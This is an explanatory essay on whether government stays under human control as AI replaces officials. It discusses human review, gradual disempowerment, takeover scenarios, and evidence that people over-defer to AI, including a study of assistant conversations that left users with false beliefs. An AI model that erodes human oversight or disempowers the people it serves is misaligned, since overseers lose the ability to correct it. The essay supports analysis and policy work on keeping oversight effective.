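# Whether AI-assisted government can stay stable once humans are no longer needed in the loop

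## What it means for humans not to be needed in government

Governments have used computers to process benefit claims and traffic fines for decades. Officials now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort cases, draft letters and recommend decisions, but in most of this work a person still decides. Some governments plan to let agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, decide cases and act on its decisions. If such systems become good enough, they could do the daily work of government without people. Researchers disagree about whether such a government would be stable and whether the people living under it would still control what it does.

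### One office, four stages

For example, a delivery driver whose hours change every week might claim housing support. At the first stage, where officials decide claims alone, a caseworker reads his payslips, calls his employer about a missing one, works out the amount and signs.

At the second stage, AI advises. Software reads the payslips and shows the caseworker a recommended amount, with reasons. She can accept it or change it, and no money moves until she does. This is called *augmentation*, where AI helps a human official who still makes the decision. The caseworker is also a *human in the loop*, a person whose approval each decision needs before it takes effect.

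At the third stage, AI's decision takes effect unless an official objects. AI sends the letter and then the payment, and the caseworker, who now has several thousand claims on a dashboard, can stop any of them. She has become a *human on the loop*, someone who watches the system and can step in but whose approval is not required. The office has also moved from augmentation to *replacement*, in which AI makes and carries out the decision and the work would continue without any human.

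By the fourth stage, no official is left who could object. The caseworkers have retired and the office has hired nobody in their place, so if a minister wanted a person to decide the driver's claim, no one would know how.

The stages differ in what would happen if all the caseworkers stayed home for a week. At the first stage, nobody would decide any claims. At the second, recommendations would pile up and the driver would get nothing. At the third, his money would arrive on time, and he would never learn that nobody was watching. The fourth stage has no caseworkers.

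The loop vocabulary is standard in American weapons policy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the operator can monitor an engagement and halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. These definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on the weapon's sophistication. The same is true of the benefits office, where the same program could run at the second, third or fourth stage. *Automated decision-making* (2022) applies the three labels to decisions in general. But *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, points out that people who talk about "the loop" often fail to specify which loop they mean.

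### A real precedent

The imaginary office resembles the Dutch agency that awards student grants. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows that agency through several decades of computerisation. Its officials once had a lot of leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they rang students to ask how they were getting on. A girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education too.

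Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and an official accepted or rejected it. Officials were still responsible on paper for assessing applications, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they pressed a button. A new law in 1986 made the change formal. Clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person looked at the case only if the student filed an objection. About ten years later students began to enter their own data, and the clerks started to disappear too.

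For ordinary grants, something close to the fourth stage has existed for a generation. The software followed fixed rules rather than using AI, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that programmed rules are enough to automate a decision. Although people no longer decided these grants individually, the agency kept managers, help-desk staff, lawyers to handle objections and, most importantly, the designers who turned the law into code. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the old caseworkers' discretion had moved to these designers, who had to choose what a vague term in a statute would mean for every student. An administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses.

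Bovens and Zouridis also thought the change would come most easily where law has an if/then form, and less easily where it lists interests for an official to weigh. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Zouridis and colleagues later applied the thesis to tax departments, social security agencies and the inspectorates that supervise permits, which are still large offices making many similar decisions. The worry about AI is that it could also weigh interests, handle objections and do the design work, which is everything the Dutch agency still needed people for.

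### Useful, mandatory, necessary

"Humans are needed in government" can mean three things. A person may be useful, in that a decision comes out better when she is involved. Her involvement may be mandatory because the law requires it. Or she may be necessary, in that the work would not get done without her.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The advisers had *formal authority*, the legal right to decide, but lacked *effective control*, the ability to change what an institution actually does. Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy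 Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), on AI in public benefits, makes much the same distinction in arguing that whoever oversees a system should have actual power to intercede in it.

Dutch speeding fines show the reverse case, in which a person was useful but was removed from the process anyway. Before 1990, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might persuade the public prosecutor to lower the fine. After the reform, cameras recorded the offence and a computer issued a fixed penalty, and Bovens and Zouridis report that the law no longer allowed the reduction. The prosecutor's judgment had been useful to that driver but was not necessary for collecting fines, and it was dropped once the legislature stopped requiring it.

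The difference between mandatory and necessary officials matters most for what follows, because it determines how much leverage they have. Necessary officials have leverage even if no statute gives it to them, since nobody can repeal a state's need for people to do its work while that need is real. Officials who are only mandatory have just the leverage the statute gives them, and only for as long as someone upholds it. A legislature can quickly repeal a signature requirement, or leave it in force while it becomes a formality, as happened to the Dutch officials with their button.

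### Three senses of "stable"

People who ask whether AI-assisted government can stay stable may mean any of three things. They may be asking whether humans and AI will continue to share the work, as they do at the second stage. They may be asking whether institutions will keep their form, with elections, a legislature, courts and agencies that retain their old names and procedures. Or they may be asking whether people will keep effective control and still be able to change course.

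Each of these can hold while the other two fail. For example, the mixed arrangement lasts if a law requiring a caseworker to sign every housing claim survives for fifty years. The other two still fail if, during that time, the government shuts the appeals tribunal and starts to rule by decree, and the caseworkers have forty seconds per claim and no way to refuse one.

The public can lose control of government even if its institutions remain. Suppose the caseworkers are gone but the ministry, the tribunal and the annual budget vote are still there. Parliament votes to raise housing support. AI systems draft the bill, the guidance and the report on its effects, but payments do not rise. No member of parliament can find out why or do anything about it.

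In a third country, voters choose by referendum to abolish the office, the ministry and the tribunal and have a single AI system make all the payments. A citizens' assembly sets the amounts each year. The assembly once ordered the system to reverse ten thousand refusals, and the system had done so by that evening. The assembly also keeps a reserve of people trained to take over the work if needed. People are still in control in this country, even though neither the mixed arrangement nor the old institutions survived.

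That last sense is the hardest to pin down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines influence as people's practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The paper distinguishes low influence at a given moment from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that no realistic means of restoring influence remain. A country whose people have little influence can therefore still be able to regain it, which is why the trained reserve matters in the example. The definition doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. A society in which forty people out of forty million hold all the influence is still under human control, though few of the others would regard that control as their own.

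### The dependence argument

The *dependence argument* gives one reason why it would matter to citizens whether the state needs human workers, even if citizens keep the vote. It holds that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) presents the version that most of the later debate addresses.

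They distinguish two kinds of influence. Explicit influence works through mechanisms that exist for the purpose, such as voting and consumer choice. Implicit influence exists because economies, states and cultures have always depended on human participation, and so have had to keep people alive, reasonably capable and willing to take part. In the benefits office, voters exert explicit influence when an election brings in a minister who promises faster payments. Caseworkers exert implicit influence when a minister secretly orders the office to refuse every tenth claim whatever its merits. He needs several hundred of them to carry out the order, and some will refuse, talk to a journalist, or find reasons to approve the claims anyway. Nobody appointed them as a check on the minister, but they act as one until the fourth stage, when he no longer needs them.

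Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including decision-making, companies and governments come under pressure to use fewer people, and those that resist fall behind. As human participation falls, so does implicit influence. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens have representation, and one with automated security forces has less reason to fear them. Explicit influence weakens too, because the separate losses reinforce each other. Firms that profit from replacing workers spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to use the state to protect human work. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they call *gradual disempowerment*.

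Gradual disempowerment can happen without betrayal or an AI that wants power. Every step can be legal and taken for a good reason, such as shortening the queue for housing support, and it may be impossible to identify a day on which humans lost control. In the more familiar story of an AI takeover, by contrast, one or more systems outwit their makers and seize control over a short period.

People might lose some of their influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with AI alone. If the humans in those teams have stopped directing the work, and the teams win because they are faster, the outputs can drift away from what people value even though a human still signs every decision. An office can officially be at the second stage when its caseworkers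 have already lost most of their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues write that society's alignment with human interests has been stable "only because of the necessity of human participation". Much of their argument depends on the word "only". If law, habit, and the convictions of people in power also keep institutions in line, then removing the need for human participation makes that alignment less stable but doesn't necessarily end it. The Dutch grants office also shows that officials whose cooperation the state needed did not always use their implicit influence for the public. Officials there held a student's car against her, and students in their offices may well have preferred the computer.

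### Three broad answers

The first answer is that the mixed arrangement gives way under competition and people lose effective control, though the institutions may well keep their form. Kulveit and colleagues add that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

The second answer is that aligned AI would preserve control. *Aligned AI* reliably does what its *principal*, the person or body it acts for, intends. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people may do almost none of the work of government and thinks this could be good, since aligned AI could be more competent and less selfish than the officials it replaces. He worries more about who the principals would be. If AI answers faithfully to a few heads of state and company executives, everyone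 else may lose power while those few keep theirs.

The third answer is that full replacement is far off, or that something will interrupt it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is far off in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect the large effects of AI to take decades, because organisations change slowly even when technology changes quickly, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. The Dutch grants office fits that picture fairly well, since it took some thirty years to automate a single kind of decision. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still defends the view but says a discontinuity could overturn it, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

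Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual disempowerment could be interrupted. He objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that speeds disempowerment up but omit the feedback that would slow it down, as if people would watch their own displacement without organising against it. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the English labourers who smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and he thinks today's displaced professionals may be better placed to organise than either. These cases are good evidence that people resist but much weaker evidence that resistance works, since, as Jedlička concedes, the direct effects were often short-lived. The machine-breakers also had an advantage that their successors might lack, because the mills and farms of the time still could not run without workers.

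## When a human reviewer still improves a decision

At the benefits office's second stage, the caseworker checks everything the software recommends. But caseworkers make mistakes too, and some of their changes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether the check makes the driver's payment more accurate depends on how often the software errs and how well the caseworker can tell its errors from its correct decisions.

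### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of AI decisions that are wrong. Let *c* be the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer catches and puts right, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Once she has finished, the remaining errors are the ones she missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and the ones she introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

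*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and this is lower than *e* only if

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

Suppose the caseworker catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct decisions. If the software errs 10% of the time, 1,000 of every 10,000 claims reach her with a wrong decision. She fixes 600 of these and misses 400, and she wrongly overturns 450 of the 9,000 correct decisions. That leaves 850 errors, so her review cuts the error rate from 10% to 8.5%.

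If the office buys better software that errs 1% of the time, only 100 claims in 10,000 arrive wrong, and she fixes 60 of them. But she also wrongly changes 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, which leaves 535 errors and raises the error rate from 1% to 5.35%. Her review reduces errors only if the software's error rate is above about 7.7%.

The caseworker is as skilled as before, but she now has far fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions she could wrongly overturn. If the AI's error rate is 1% and she still catches 60% of the errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overturns fewer than about six correct decisions in every thousand.

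This arithmetic weights all errors equally, which no office should do. With the better software she fixes 60 decisions and spoils 495, so her review is still worthwhile if each error she fixes would have done more than about eight times as much harm as each error she introduces. That could easily be true if the software typically errs by cutting off someone's rent and she typically errs by a few euros.

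An average also hides rare disasters. A faulty update might stop payments overnight to every claimant whose landlord lives abroad, and a caseworker who notices the next morning may make up for years of small mistakes. An average also doesn't show whom the errors favour. If the minister who wanted every tenth claim refused gives that order to software, the software's record can look perfect by the ministry's own standard, and a reviewer who refuses to go along will be recorded as overturning correct decisions. A reviewer can also be worth keeping for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The driver may want to explain his hours to a person who can answer for the outcome, and many laws require such a person.

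### Cyborg periods and chess

*Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) describes a similar turning point for whole fields of work. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths and work better together than either does alone. In the AI period, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". Different fields make these transitions at different times, and some may skip the cyborg period or never leave it. Kulveit and Hadshar think even a short cyborg period could be pivotal, because people are then more capable than ever before and can still change course.

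Chess is one of their examples of a field that has gone through all of this. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any mix of people and computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later recounted that two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers to win it. He credited the amateurs' skill in directing their programs, which he said mattered more than knowing chess well.

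People usually underestimate how hard it is to establish whether a person adds anything to a chess program today. In the discussion under Kulveit and Hadshar's post, one reader objected, based on a 2016 interview, that teams of people and programs still seemed to beat programs alone in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. A reply argued that the player can just do what the program recommends, and that more computing power would now probably add more strength than the person does. Most top-level correspondence games end in draws, which makes any remaining difference hard to detect. So the human contribution has probably fallen to about zero, but there is little evidence that people make the program's play worse.

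A player who always follows the program has *c* = 0 and *f* = 0 in the formula above, and so does an official who approves everything. The error rate after her review is the same as the software's, so the government pays her salary without gaining any accuracy. The Dutch grant officials who pressed a button in the early 1980s were close to this position.

One participant in the discussion proposed a test based on how best to spend $1,000 on a task. The task is in its cyborg period as long as the best spending includes both people and AI, and in its AI period once moving the last dollar from AI to people would make the result worse. The participant concedes that people who give a well-aligned AI preferences and feedback stay valuable even then, but leaves open which period that would be. This exception is small in chess, where the rules fix the goal, but very large in government, where decisions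 such as how generous housing support should be depend on what people want. The history of chess is therefore a fair guide to deciding claims under given rules, but a poor guide to setting the rules.

### Experiments with human-AI teams

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. On average, the teams did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did about 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

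The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in the second stage at the benefits office.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so the difference between the combined results comes entirely from *c* and *f*. With the hotel reviews, errors rose to 31%, so people spoiled at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they fixed any wrong ones.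 With the birds, errors fell to 10%, so people must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and draws on an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the teams scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Those comparisons are a small and possibly unusual subset, and the effects vary a lot between experiments. Because peer review takes time, many of the models in these papers are weaker than those an office can buy now, so the balance has probably shifted further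 toward AI alone.

In medicine, comparing clinicians who use AI only with clinicians who don't can mislead. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI. In all six settings, covering 8,723 judgments, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. For melanoma, AI support raised the clinicians' score by 0.084, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they still scored 0.021 below the AI. A hospital that measured only the improvement would have kept a process less accurate than the software alone.

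Khosravi and Huo also cite a coding benchmark with the opposite pattern. The AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. The benchmark's designers built it for collaboration, so it is good evidence that cyborg-period tasks exist but little evidence of how common they are.

In the mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a perfectly rational person who combines her evidence with the AI's does at least as well as she or the AI would alone, and strictly better unless the AI's evidence already contains all of hers. Adding a real person can hurt, though, because people trust the AI too much or too little, or treat shared evidence as if it were independent. For example, if a caseworker and the software both read the same misleading payslip, she may take their agreement as confirmation.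 Once people make such mistakes in the model, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

Based on the model, a useful reviewer probably needs information that the software lacks. A caseworker can get it by phoning the driver's employer. A reviewer who sees only the file that the software has already processed has much less to add, however conscientious she is.

### Two reasons for more optimism

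In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical participant judged 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, human–AI teams did slightly better than the best performer alone (0.12), while teams without feedback did slightly worse (−0.17).

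The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, and explanations without feedback with a loss of 0.31. No experiment varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may be responsible for the difference, and the estimated gains are too uncertain to rule out zero. If Berger and colleagues are right, benefits offices are poor places to learn. A caseworker who wrongly refuses the driver finds out only if he appeals, and one who pays him too much may never find out.

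The other reason for optimism is that conversation seems to work better than advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, so that they beat GPT-4o alone, and working with Llama raised it by about 16. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. Both models date from 2024, so people would probably add less to a current one.

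Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to 1,621 people who had received a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not ask questions. Those people did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. They also captured only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to trust the AI. A caseworker who sees a recommended amount on her screen is in a situation much closer to this than to a conversation. An office could let her question the software about the missing payslip, but that takes time, and offices usually buy the software to save time.

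### Forecasting and breast screening

In skilled work, AI can go from trailing humans to roughly matching them very quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots. In the spring quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a statistical tie, though the four best individual forecasters were still human. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate benchmark, which compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

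Neither comparison tested a team that combined professionals and bots. Such a team might still beat either group alone, because two equally good forecasters who make different mistakes can correct each other. But weak members can drag a group down. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did. An agency that found in early 2025 that its experts improved on AI forecasts would need to test this again, because the lead that justified the experts' role has almost disappeared.

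The best trial of AI-assisted work so far is in breast screening. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and AI support did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

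*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes the trial as a comparison of AI-supported reading with standard double reading. In the AI arm, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also helped them read the scans. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists alone, in fewer radiologist hours. But because the trial had no AI-only arm, we can't tell from it whether the radiologists in the AI arm improved on the AI.

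*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) comes closer to that question. In about 116,000 cases from five screening services, the AI alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. It would also have recalled slightly more women for further tests (6.5% versus 5.5%). The study doesn't test screening without radiologists, because somebody still has to examine the women who are recalled.

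### Arranging the review

The Swedish arrangement suggests that reviewers are more useful when they check only the cases where errors are likely than when they check everything. Suppose the benefits software errs 1% of the time, and 80% of its errors fall in the 5% of claims that it marks as doubtful. Among 10,000 claims, the 500 doubtful ones contain 80 errors, a rate of 16%. The caseworker reviews only these. She fixes 48 errors, misses 32 and spoils 21 correct decisions. With the 20 errors in the claims nobody reviewed, the total is 73, compared with 100 for the software alone and 535 when she reviews every claim. This gain depends on the software marking the right claims as doubtful, and the review won't catch errors that the software makes with high confidence.

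Another option is to ask the person for her judgment before she sees the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. At every skill level, the procedure did better than showing people the AI's advice, by 8 percentage points for the weakest decision-makers and 1.9 for the strongest.

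One reason a tie-breaker might work is that the AI's decision changes only if two people reject it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of wrongly overturning a correct decision falls from 5% to 0.25% (5% of 5%). The chance of correcting an error also falls, from 60% to 36%, but overturning fewer correct decisions usually matters more.

| AI error rate | Error rate after one reviewer | Error rate if a second person must agree to each change |
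|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.00% | 13.00% |
| 10% | 8.50% | 6.63% |
| 5% | 6.75% | 3.44% |
| 1% | 5.35% | 0.89% |

One reviewer is better than two when the software is poor, because the second also blocks some good corrections. When the software is accurate, adding the second reviewer as a tie-breaker turns review from harmful to slightly beneficial, and the break-even point drops from 7.7% to about 0.7%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, since two caseworkers with the same training and the same file will often make the same mistake.

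### How review decays

So far *c* and *f* have been fixed numbers, but they change as people get used to the software. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with an automated system even when other evidence should raise doubts.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, both with and without AI support. They found 307 of the 379 cancers without AI and 284 with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught on their own and found 16 that they had missed without it.

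With AI they also correctly cleared 326 of the healthy cases, up from 255, so they got more cases right overall even though they missed more cancers. The AI may have made them more reluctant to flag a case as cancer, which is useful in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. But anyone who looked only at the overall error rate would have seen an improvement and not noticed the extra missed cancers.

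The evidence on public officials is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were more wary because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm on families claiming childcare benefits.

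These results are less reassuring than they look. People who defer equally to algorithms and experts may still defer too much to both. A single decision on paper also can't show how someone behaves after the software has been right about five thousand claims in a row.

Later work is less encouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. They were not government officials, but a caseworker who decides on housing support does a rather similar job.

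*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, is a rare large study of deference outside the laboratory. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Of the ratings checked against human ones, more than 95% were within one level.

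Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate including moderate cases was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development. Users who handed over decisions often accepted complete scripts for messages to partners or employers and seldom pushed back. Some returned to say they regretted sending the messages.

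In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had changed or different people were rating it. Users also rated these cases more positively than average.

An official with a legal duty and a case file is in a different position from a person asking what to text her boyfriend. Deciding claims may be closer to the technical conversations, where the problem was rare. But the ratings suggest that an agency could be misled if it judges its software by asking staff whether they like it, because people who defer too much may be satisfied.

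### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also lose the ability to do the work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. Still, such a large drop within months is worrying because these doctors had years of practice.

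Some skills can be lost without harm. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation, and who are no less in control of their lives. But a reviewer's skill at catching errors is the reason for having her there. If the caseworker's catch rate falls from 60% to 30% and she still overturns 5% of correct decisions, the software's error rate at which her review breaks even rises from 7.7% to about 14%. As the software improves, its error rate becomes less likely to be high enough for her review to help.

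Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them. A caseworker who joins an office after routine claims are automated may never have worked out a claim from scratch. An office can slow this loss of skill by having staff decide some claims unaided every week. It can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding claims with known errors to the queue, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans.

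### Volume

Even alert and skilled reviewers need time. Suppose a national agency makes 200,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every decision would take about 16,700 hours a day, which is the work of about 2,080 full-time reviewers on eight-hour shifts, before allowing for holidays and illness. A staff that large makes the review step an obvious target for savings. With 200 reviewers, each decision would get 29 seconds. That is hardly enough time to open the driver's payslips, let alone call his employer, so most reviewers would approve nearly everything.

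Estimating how often the software errs takes far less work, because reviewers can check a random sample. If the true error rate is 1%, about 9,500 decisions are enough to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points, and 100 reviewers could check them in a day. But if those reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly fault 5% of correct decisions, they will report an error rate of about 5.5%, more than five times the true rate. For a reliable estimate, the agency would need several people to judge each sampled claim independently, with enough time to phone the employer.

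## What leads governments to drop the human step

A government may remove human reviewers even when they still improve its decisions. It may be unable to afford them, it may fear a rival state that works without them, or its rulers may want officials who never refuse an order.

### Cost and speed

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called the usual advice to keep a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants AI agents to do the work and then report back to staff.

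Rojas would let agents run without a person only if each agent had a minimal role and minimal privileges. The agency would also need a good risk management framework, an analysis of its networks and a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the outside world. He would also monitor networks and tools continuously on zero-trust principles, which means repeatedly checking that every user and program has permission to act.

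These safeguards limit the damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do to a network, but they do much less to reveal a bad decision that the agent had permission to make. An agent would need very few privileges to wrongly refuse the delivery driver's housing claim.

Of the other officials Will quotes, only Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, openly took the opposite side. He wants humans in the loop, and said that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. Others stressed governance without saying whether a person should approve each action. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health is building infrastructure to apply data and spending policies to AI, and Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration described using only specific models, with continuous monitoring.

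Rojas gave one manager's view, but his reasoning could apply to any agency that has lost staff. He starts from the shortage of people, not from evidence that the agents are accurate enough to go unchecked. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, describes a similar gap in Britain. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the civil service that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI can do better, quicker and to the same standard. The same week, his technology secretary said the number of civil servants "will go down". Starmer's rule would keep a reviewer who does her task better than AI, but a target for cutting staff might remove her.

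Governments can also plan in advance how review will shrink. Utah already lets an AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Suppose a state went further and let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions for the next 400 only after they have taken effect, and then check a weekly sample.

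The early stages would provide only a little evidence about safety. Even if the AI makes no mistakes with its first 100 patients, its true error rate could be about 3%, since a system with that error rate has roughly a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes with 100 patients. After 500 patients without a mistake, the corresponding rate is 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne, particularly if the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but it would be far too high for a drug that kills if prescribed wrongly.

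The weekly sample could also miss a new fault. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 1%, the next sample has an 82% chance of containing no errors. A staged plan is safer if a bad result automatically restores the earlier stage while physicians are still available to staff it.

Handovers can go much faster in an organisation that is free to change how it works. Anthropic released the first version of Claude in 2023, and by 2026 Claude wrote most of the company's code, with engineers directing and reviewing its work. That handover took under four years, while the Dutch grants office took about thirty to automate one kind of decision. However, an AI company has unusually skilled staff and no statute prescribing how it writes software.

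### The UAE's plan to automate half of government

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said the purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government also expects lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services. It plans to introduce the system in phases, assessing performance before each wider rollout.

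The plan covers most of what a government does. The Cabinet's list for the first phase includes services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) adds human resources, finance, procurement, internal audit and writing government strategy. Two central bodies, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, have set their own target of 75% AI agent deployment, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

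It may be hard to tell when the government has reached its target of half. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, a team headed by the minister sets each ministry's targets and indicators for the change. One ministry might count a service as transformed when AI drafts the decision, and another only when AI also carries it out. A country could therefore meet the target with augmentation, replacement or any mixture of the two.

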